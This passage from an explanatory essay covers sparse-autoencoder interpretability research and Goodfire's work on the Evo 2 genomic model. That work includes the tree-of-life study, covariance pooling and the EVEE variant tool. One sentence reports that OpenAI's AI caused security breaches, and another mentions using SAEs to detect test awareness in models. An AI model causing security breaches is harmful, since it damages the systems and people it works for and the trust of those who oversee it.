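The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The remaining 45% may include whatever is specific to Einstein. A smaller dictionary can also partly compress almost any set of related directions, so the split alone does not show that GPT-2 assembles Einstein from "German" and "scientist". To show that, researchers would need to change each part separately inside the model and see whether later layers respond to each change. The multiple-choice test shows only that the descriptions of the parts fit the whole.

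The split is still enough to reject the claim that the latents are indivisible. The colour-and-shape example gives a reason to expect the same in other models, because the training objective favours merged latents. Leask and colleagues did not claim that the meta-latents were the true atoms, and were unsure whether canonical units exist.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, object that researchers invoke properties such as atomicity without first saying what the features are for. They define an atomic unit as something that gets credit for an output without being divided further, at a chosen level of explanation. Einstein could then be a good unit for explaining how a model answers a question about famous physicists, but a poor one for studying how it represents nationality.

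Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, treats divisibility as a defect to train away, although he concedes that Einstein "may still be a good use of a dictionary element". He trained an SAE and a meta-SAE together and penalised the SAE whenever the meta-SAE could easily rebuild the SAE's directions. In GPT-2 Large, this split a latent for "too" into one for "too hot" and one for "me too". The overall improvement was modest. A measure of how often latents occur together fell by 7.5%, and an automated interpretability score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, but reconstruction error rose by 9.3% and only 51.6% of the matched latents scored higher than before.

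The 2025 paper's results on uniqueness are more favourable to SAEs than its title suggests. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of the latents had a close match. *Position* (2025), which argues that the field should prioritise consistency, cites overlaps as low as 30% for standard SAEs, but reports that careful choices of architecture and training can produce high consistency. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says that, as a "bare minimum", repeated training should give roughly the same dictionary, because people use SAEs to steer and oversee models.

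Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting point. Using the same 0.7 threshold, they found that a latent reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. The latents that reappeared in nearly every run contributed most of what was needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable latents rarely reappeared individually, but as a group they spanned much the same region of activation space in each run. This suggests that the region is real and that each SAE divides it differently.

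Leask and colleagues recommended trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task. In their tests, the size that best detected known properties of a text, such as its language or sentiment, varied between datasets. Much current use of SAEs does not need canonical units. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes SAEs as a valuable tool for finding signs of distress or awareness of being tested in its models. The problems it reports are that a short transcript can produce thousands of latent activations and that many of the latents concern only syntax or particular words.

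### Counting bits instead of latents

In *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), Kola Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey challenged the use of sparsity as a proxy for interpretability. Sparsity alone would favour an SAE with a separate latent for every activation vector in the dataset. Exactly one latent would be active for each vector, and the dictionary would be a list of memorised examples. Ayonrinde and Pearce contributed equally to the paper, which appeared at two workshops of the machine learning conference NeurIPS.

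They proposed using the minimum description length principle, which prefers the shortest description that is accurate enough. Imagine sending a model's activations to a friend. You send the decoder once, then a list of active latents and their values for each input. With enough inputs the cost of the decoder becomes negligible, and the cost per input is at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ m) bits

where L₀ is the number of active latents, B the number of bits for each value and m the dictionary size. Each active latent costs log₂ m bits to identify, so a larger dictionary makes every entry more expensive.

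For a typical GPT-2 SAE with 65 active latents out of 25,000 and 7 bits per value, this gives 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending the model's 768 raw activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. *Interpretability as Compression* gives 13,993 bits for the dictionary of memorised examples. A reader of the forum version could not reproduce that number, and one of the authors explained that they had multiplied the 1,999 bits needed to identify the entry by the 7 bits for its value. The formula adds them, which gives 2,006. With this correction, the ordinary SAE still needs the fewest bits, but memorising needs fewer than sending the raw activations. The comparison also favours the SAE, as the authors acknowledge, because its reconstruction loses some information and the other two are exact.

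A more precise count uses how often each latent is active. A latent that is simply on or off, and is on for a fraction p of inputs, costs

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits on average. Suppose features A and B each occur in 10% of inputs, independently of each other. Two latents cost 2H(0.10) = 0.94 bits. An SAE could instead learn three latents, for A alone (9% of inputs), B alone (9%) and both together (1%). The average number of active latents falls from 0.20 to 0.19, but the cost rises to 2H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.95 bits. If A and B occur together in 5% of inputs, each of the three latents is on 5% of the time and the total is only 3H(0.05) = 0.86 bits. Sparsity favours the extra latent in both cases, while description length favours it only when the combination is common enough.

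In the paper's experiment, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths and sparsities on the MNIST handwritten digits, all to the same reconstruction error, and compared their description lengths. The sparsest SAEs learned something close to whole digits, and the densest learned small fragments. The shortest description came from an SAE in between, whose latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The result is appealing, but strokes are an obvious answer for images as simple as digits, and the paper has no comparable search for the best SAE on a language model.

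### Is a shorter description a better explanation?

Ayonrinde and colleagues thought compression was not enough. A complicated nonlinear decoder might need fewer bits, but nobody could interpret one latent without knowing the values of the others. So before counting bits, they required "independent additivity", meaning that a person can understand each latent separately and add up the explanations.

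Even with this requirement, the shortest code can contain merged latents. In the colour-and-shape example, suppose all nine combinations are equally common. The six separate latents take 6H(1/3) = 5.5 bits to encode and the nine combined ones take 9H(1/9) = 4.5 bits, so minimizing description length selects the dictionary that Leask and colleagues used to illustrate the problem. The formula counts the bits for each latent separately and doesn't account for the fact that a blue shape is never red. A code that used this fact would be the same length for both dictionaries and give no reason to prefer either.

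Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) extended the communication view in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, proving that requiring each latent to represent a single concept can never improve the best available trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, and often makes it worse. In a toy example with four concepts and three latents, the latents were nearly pure at first, but training rotated them into mixtures because mixtures gave a smaller error. Training favors mixtures most strongly when concepts often occur together. The theory counts active latents rather than bits, so it does not apply directly to the 2024 criterion, but co-occurrence also determines the result in the A and B example above.

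Description length is therefore most useful for choosing between SAEs that are already accurate and readable. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also gives it a limited role, treating conciseness as one of several measures of simplicity, and simplicity as one virtue of a theory alongside accuracy, consistency, scope and fruitfulness.

Pearce's two papers are in some tension over what to do next. Leask and colleagues accepted that different tasks need different dictionary sizes. In the forum discussion of the compression paper, one of its authors hoped for a single SAE with the right properties, perhaps a hierarchical one for people who want coarser features. In the paper's example, a code that includes "bird" only when "animal" is active always needs fewer bits than one with separate latents for birds and other animals, even though more latents are active at once.

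The 2024 paper also mentioned autoencoders that switch on whole groups of directions together. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) built autoencoders of this type at Goodfire in *Structuring Sparsity*, whose 25 authors include Pearce, Sharkey and Tigges. For each input, the SAE chooses a few blocks, each made up of several directions. The values within a block give a position in a small space, which can represent a curve or surface that no single direction could.

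On synthetic data made from known shapes, the blocks recovered 93% to 97% of each shape's variance, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE. The data followed the same assumptions as the method, which put the ordinary SAE at a disadvantage. On the vision model DINOv3, blocks needed fewer bits than an ordinary SAE to describe the activations, and the concepts they found typically had two to four dimensions. In InceptionV1, an older vision model, well-known neurons that detect curves at different angles read from one continuous shape. An ordinary SAE would have to divide that shape into separate latents, and there may be no single correct way to divide it.

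## Interpreting genomic models at Goodfire

Pearce's current employer, Goodfire, describes itself as a research company that uses interpretability to "understand, learn from, and design AI systems". Part of its business is studying scientific models, on the theory that a network that predicts biological data well may contain knowledge biologists can extract. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (November 2026), OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times that summer, while their staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches.

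At Goodfire, Pearce mainly studies Evo 2, a genomic foundation model. Genomic foundation models are large networks trained to predict DNA sequence, and researchers can reuse their activations for other tasks. The Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, built Evo 2 with NVIDIA and several universities. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* reports that the model was trained on over 9.3 trillion nucleotides (the letters of DNA) from more than 128,000 genomes. Goodfire joined the project before the first release in February 2025 and decomposed the model's activations into features. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page reports features for sequence, structure and function.

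Pearce probably joined the work on Evo 2 after that first effort, between February and August 2025. He is not an author of the February preprint, but Goodfire published his first study of the model in August, and he is an author of the *Nature* version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2026). He could have joined the company itself earlier. MATS still listed him at Goodfire in June 2026, and there is no sign that he has moved since.

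Thomas Dooms, Pearce's co-author on bilinear layers, now also works at Goodfire. An account on the company's site named tdooms-goodfire published *ESM-C layer 60 manifolds*, an analysis of a protein model. Sharkey and Tigges have also contributed to Goodfire's research, but may not be employees.

### The tree of life in Evo 2

In the August 2025 study *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2*, Pearce returned to evolution, the subject of his doctorate, this time by studying a neural network. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026) cites the study as "Pearce et al. 2025", which indicates that he is the first author. Pearce and his coauthors examined whether species that are close on the evolutionary tree are also close in Evo 2's activations.

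It used more than 2,400 species of bacteria. For each one, the researchers sampled stretches of 4,000 nucleotides covering about 5% of the genome and ran them through the model. They took the activations at layer 24 of 32 and averaged them over the last 2,000 nucleotides of each stretch, so that the model always had some context. Averaging over the stretches then gave one vector, or embedding, per species.

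The distance between two species on an evolutionary tree is the total length of the branches connecting them. Straight-line distance between embeddings may match this poorly if the embeddings lie on a curved surface, just as a tunnel through the Earth is shorter than any route over the ground. The researchers therefore connected each species to its 27 nearest neighbours, measured by the angle between embeddings, and found the shortest path between every pair of species in the resulting graph. The path lengths had a correlation of 0.78 with evolutionary distance.

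They also trained a linear projection into a small number of dimensions so that the angles between projected embeddings would match evolutionary distances directly. They tested it on whole branches of the tree held out from training, about 20% of the species, and found a correlation of 0.98.

In October 2025, Jake Yukich and a fellow participant in ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers, tried to reproduce the study in four and a half days on one graphics processor. Their write-up, *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), compares the two sets of results:

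| Distance between embeddings | Measure | Goodfire | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | Spearman | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Shortest path through the graph | Pearson | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| Angle in the learned subspace | Pearson | 0.98 | 0.504 |

The reproducers found the same general pattern, including visible clusters of related bacteria, but it was much weaker. They thought their data was the most likely cause. They had taken 2,458 species from three chunks of Evo 2's training data, which may have overrepresented some lineages and left others sparse, and a nearest-neighbour graph works badly in sparse regions. Goodfire had also not specified which species it used or how it trained the projection, so the reproducers had to guess.

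The gap is largest for cosine distance, in the first row of the table. That measure involves no graph and no training, so a badly connected graph or a poorly trained projection cannot explain its gap. The problem probably started with the choice of species or the extraction of the embeddings. The reproducers also pointed out that they tested their projection on the same species they trained it on, while Goodfire used held-out branches. But testing on training data normally makes a result look better, so this difference makes the gap harder to explain. The reproduction supports the claim that Evo 2's activations contain information about evolutionary relationships, but not a correlation anywhere near 0.98.

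### Does Evo 2 use the tree?

Even a perfect correlation would not show what Evo 2 does with this information. Related species have similar DNA, so a model that gives similar embeddings to similar DNA will reproduce much of the tree without computing anything about ancestry. If evolution only changed single letters of DNA, you could write each genome as a list of numbers, without a neural network, and the distances between the lists would track evolutionary distance very well.

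Averaging over scattered stretches of DNA rules out this simplest version, since the embeddings no longer line up letter by letter. It does not remove statistics that hold across a whole genome, such as the proportion of G and C or the frequencies of short sequences. These differ between lineages, and tracking them would help a model predict the next nucleotide. Goodfire's post has a section on separating evolutionary relationships from sequence similarity, but critics consider it inadequate for this reason.

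Finding the relationships on a compact surface is only weak evidence that the model uses them. Even a random projection of high-dimensional data onto fewer dimensions often roughly preserves distances, and Goodfire trained its projection specifically to match the tree.

Two further tests would help. The first is to predict evolutionary distance from G and C content and short-sequence frequencies alone, using the same held-out branches, and see how much Evo 2 adds. The second is to move a bacterium's activations towards another lineage and check whether the predicted DNA changes to match. Goodfire did a similar experiment in *The World Inside Neural Networks*, using a small model trained to predict images of a car on a hill. The car's position formed a curve in the model's activations, and when the researchers moved the activations along that curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly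 over the hill.

### Covariance pooling

The species embeddings depended on averaging, which most researchers also use to summarize a genomic model's output. The model produces one vector per token (a nucleotide or a short piece of DNA), but researchers usually want to know about a gene thousands of tokens long. The standard approach is to average the vectors, which is called mean pooling, and train a linear probe on the result. In Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling*, Dooms, Nicholas Wang and Pearce (2026) argued that averaging discards information about which features occur together.

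Their example is a protein that binds to RNA only where a particular sequence sits inside an unpaired loop. Suppose one RNA molecule has the sequence in the loop, and another has both the sequence and a loop, but in different places. The protein binds only to the first, but the two molecules' averages can be identical.

Suppose the first number in each token's vector marks the sequence and the second marks the loop. The first molecule has the tokens (1,1) and (0,0), and the second has (1,0) and (0,1). Both have the mean (½, ½), so no probe on the mean can tell them apart.

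Covariance pooling averages the products of the features instead. If X is the matrix with one row per token and T is the number of tokens, it computes the second moment

C = (1/T) XᵀX

For the two molecules this gives

C₁ = [½ ½; ½ ½]  and  C₂ = [½ 0; 0 ½]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The off-diagonal entry is ½ when the sequence and the loop coincide and 0 when they do not. The order of the tokens still makes no difference, so C shows that two features coincided but not where.

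The full matrix is too big to be practical. The 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 has 4,096 numbers per token, so C would have nearly 17 million entries, and a probe with that many weights would easily overfit when the human genome has only about 20,000 genes to learn from. Dooms and colleagues therefore project each token through two learned matrices, L and R, before multiplying:

M = (1/T) (XL)ᵀ(XR)

L and R have 64 columns each, so M has 4,096 entries. Researchers can train the projections together with a probe on labelled data, or without labels by requiring that M contain enough information to reconstruct C.

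The method is closely related to Pearce's earlier work. A linear probe on M multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results. Put the weights in a matrix P and write xₜ for the vector of token t. The score is then

Σₐᵦ Pₐᵦ Mₐᵦ = (1/T) Σₜ (Lᵀxₜ)ᵀ P (Rᵀxₜ) = (1/T) Σₜ xₜᵀ (L P Rᵀ) xₜ

The probe applies the same function, xᵀQx with Q = LPRᵀ, to each token and averages the results. This is the function a bilinear layer computes for one output, and Q is its interaction matrix. The eigenvector method from the 2024 papers therefore applies to the probe and would show which combinations of features drive its score. In the RNA example, a probe that uses only the off-diagonal entry computes the average of x₁x₂, which is ½ for the first molecule and 0 for the second.

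The team tested the method on a different genomic model, NTv3. Covariance pooling improved R² (the share of variance explained) by 52.9% over mean pooling when predicting 39 kinds of genomic measurement, such as how accessible the DNA is. On 763 labels for gene function, it improved AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks examples, by 8.4%. Goodfire called these "small-scale experiments to sanity-check the approach".

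Some of the improvement could come from the probe's greater flexibility, since it computes products and the linear probe on the mean does not. A bilinear probe on the mean would be a useful control because it also computes products, but only after averaging has removed the information about what occurred together.

### From DNA variants to disease

The larger application followed in April 2026, when Goodfire and the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, released the Evo Variant Effect Explorer (EVEE), which addresses a common problem in genetic medicine. A patient's genome contains many variants, or differences from the reference sequence, and doctors look up their effects in ClinVar, a public database. But about 2 million of the 4.2 million variants there are "of uncertain significance", which gives doctors little to act on.

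In *EVEE* (2026), Pearce, Dooms and colleagues used Evo 2 to estimate whether a genetic variant causes disease. They ran the reference and variant sequences through the model, took the difference between the two sets of activations and trained a covariance-pooling probe on it. They did not retrain Evo 2, whose training data had included no human genetic variation.

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) adapted the probe to melons and described the steps in more detail in *A Frozen Plant DNA Language Model for Computational Prioritization and Functional Annotation*. Their version keeps the 256 positions where the activations differ most, projects each difference down to 64 numbers in two ways and computes the covariance between the two projections. It then shrinks the largest eigenvalues, so that a few strong patterns do not dominate, and applies a bilinear readout. Because of these last steps, the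 simple formula for a linear probe no longer describes the whole calculation.

The human probe had an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 single-letter variants (833,000 in the abstract on the preprint listing). AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen disease-causing variant scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probe therefore misranks about three in a thousand such pairs, which is different from diagnosing 99.7% of variants correctly.

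The probe also scored 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, although it was trained only on single-letter changes. Pearce and colleagues report that it outperformed existing tools, some of which handle fewer types of variants. AlphaMissense, for example, handles only variants that swap one amino acid in a protein for another, while many disease-causing variants affect splicing or gene regulation.

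### How the explanations work

A doctor cannot learn from a score alone what a variant does. The team therefore trained a second set of probes to recognise known biological annotations in the reference sequence, such as splice sites, regulatory elements and parts of proteins. For each variant, they measured how far the probes' predictions shifted from the reference, and the list of these shifts is the variant's disruption profile. The public dataset has about 4,900 probe outputs for each of 4,252,870 variants.

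A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Goodfire's example, then writes an explanation based on the profile, the disease score and background information on the gene. To evaluate the explanations, the team took 154 variants whose ClinVar classification had strong expert support. A language model graded each explanation for accuracy, specificity and coverage of the mechanism. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* reports an average score of 3.8 out of 5 with the disruption profiles and 2.8 with only the basic information about each variant.

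The comparison is sensible because a language model may have been trained on a lot of text about a famous gene and could write a decent explanation without Evo 2. The extra point suggests the profiles contribute something. But the grader was also a language model. Well-studied variants are also the easiest to explain, so the result may not carry over to the 2 million uncertain variants, which are the ones doctors most need help with.

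These texts may also fail to explain the prediction, because the disease probe and the annotation probes are separate classifiers, even though they use the same activations. A profile might show a disrupted splice site while the disease probe's high score depended on something else, such as how well evolution has conserved that stretch of DNA. The text could then describe the biology correctly without explaining the score. One way to check would be to remove the splice-site information from the activations and see whether the score falls.

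### How far to trust the results

The headline AUROC depends on how the researchers split variants between the training and test sets. Goodfire mentions "held-out data" in its post but does not describe the split. Nearby variants share most of their surrounding sequence, and ClinVar's entries for some genes are mostly harmful or mostly harmless, so if variants from one gene are in both sets, a probe can do well partly by identifying the gene.

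In the melon study, leakage accounted for almost all of the apparent performance of the same type of probe. Sun and colleagues first obtained an AUROC of 0.748. After they separated training and test variants by chromosome and by blocks of linked DNA, it fell to about 0.51, which is no better than guessing. The study is not a test of EVEE, because it used a different DNA model and much cruder labels than ClinVar's, counting any variant within 20,000 nucleotides of a marker for fruit quality as a positive example.

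Pearce and colleagues have some evidence against that explanation. They report that the probe also works on labels from outside ClinVar, taken from laboratory experiments that measured the effects of many mutations in the genes BRCA1, BRCA2, TP53 and LDLR. However, the probe's training data may have included other variants in these genes, so a test on genes absent from that data would be stronger.

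*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how well Evo 2 predicts harmful variants in a single gene without a trained probe. It scored variants in ACVRL1, a gene involved in a blood-vessel disorder, by how much each one lowered the probability Evo 2 assigned to the sequence. The AUROC was 0.797, but only 13 of the 309 labelled variants were harmless, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.656 to 0.921. If EVEE's probe does much better than this within individual genes, training on ClinVar is adding information about variants and not just about genes.

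In June 2026, Zhou, Huang and Li raised a broader challenge in *Position: Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*. They used a language model to survey 3,575 papers on interpretable machine learning in genomics. In 86% of them, the researchers used only one interpretability method. Nearly half of the papers relied on visual inspection, most reported just one to three successes, and fewer than 3% included laboratory experiments to check the interpretation.

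They then tested five methods that score how much each DNA position contributes to a prediction. On three genomic models, the average rank correlation between any two methods was below 0.4. For two of the five DNA-binding proteins they studied, the methods almost never found the true binding site, although it was easy to pick out a few examples that looked convincing.

This test included neither Evo 2 nor EVEE, and annotation probes work differently from the methods that failed. But Zhou and colleagues also proposed standards, and EVEE meets several of them. The EVEE paper reports results over a very large set of variants, breaks down the disease probe's performance by type of variant, and compares the explanations with a baseline. Predictions for the whole database are also public, including any that are wrong, rather than just a handful of attractive examples.

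EVEE does less well on the explanations themselves. Zhou and colleagues recommend using at least three interpretability methods and testing whether an explanation reflects what the model relied on. Goodfire's post describes one method and no such test. The 154 variants also had well-established classifications, whereas the proposed standards call for a sample across the whole range, including failures.

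Goodfire concedes part of this. It calls the predictions hypotheses that need experimental validation and says experts should review the written explanations. It also acknowledges that the annotation probes can identify only known mechanisms, and suggests using sparse autoencoders to look for new ones. The paper was under peer review when Goodfire released the tool, and no outcome appears to be public yet.
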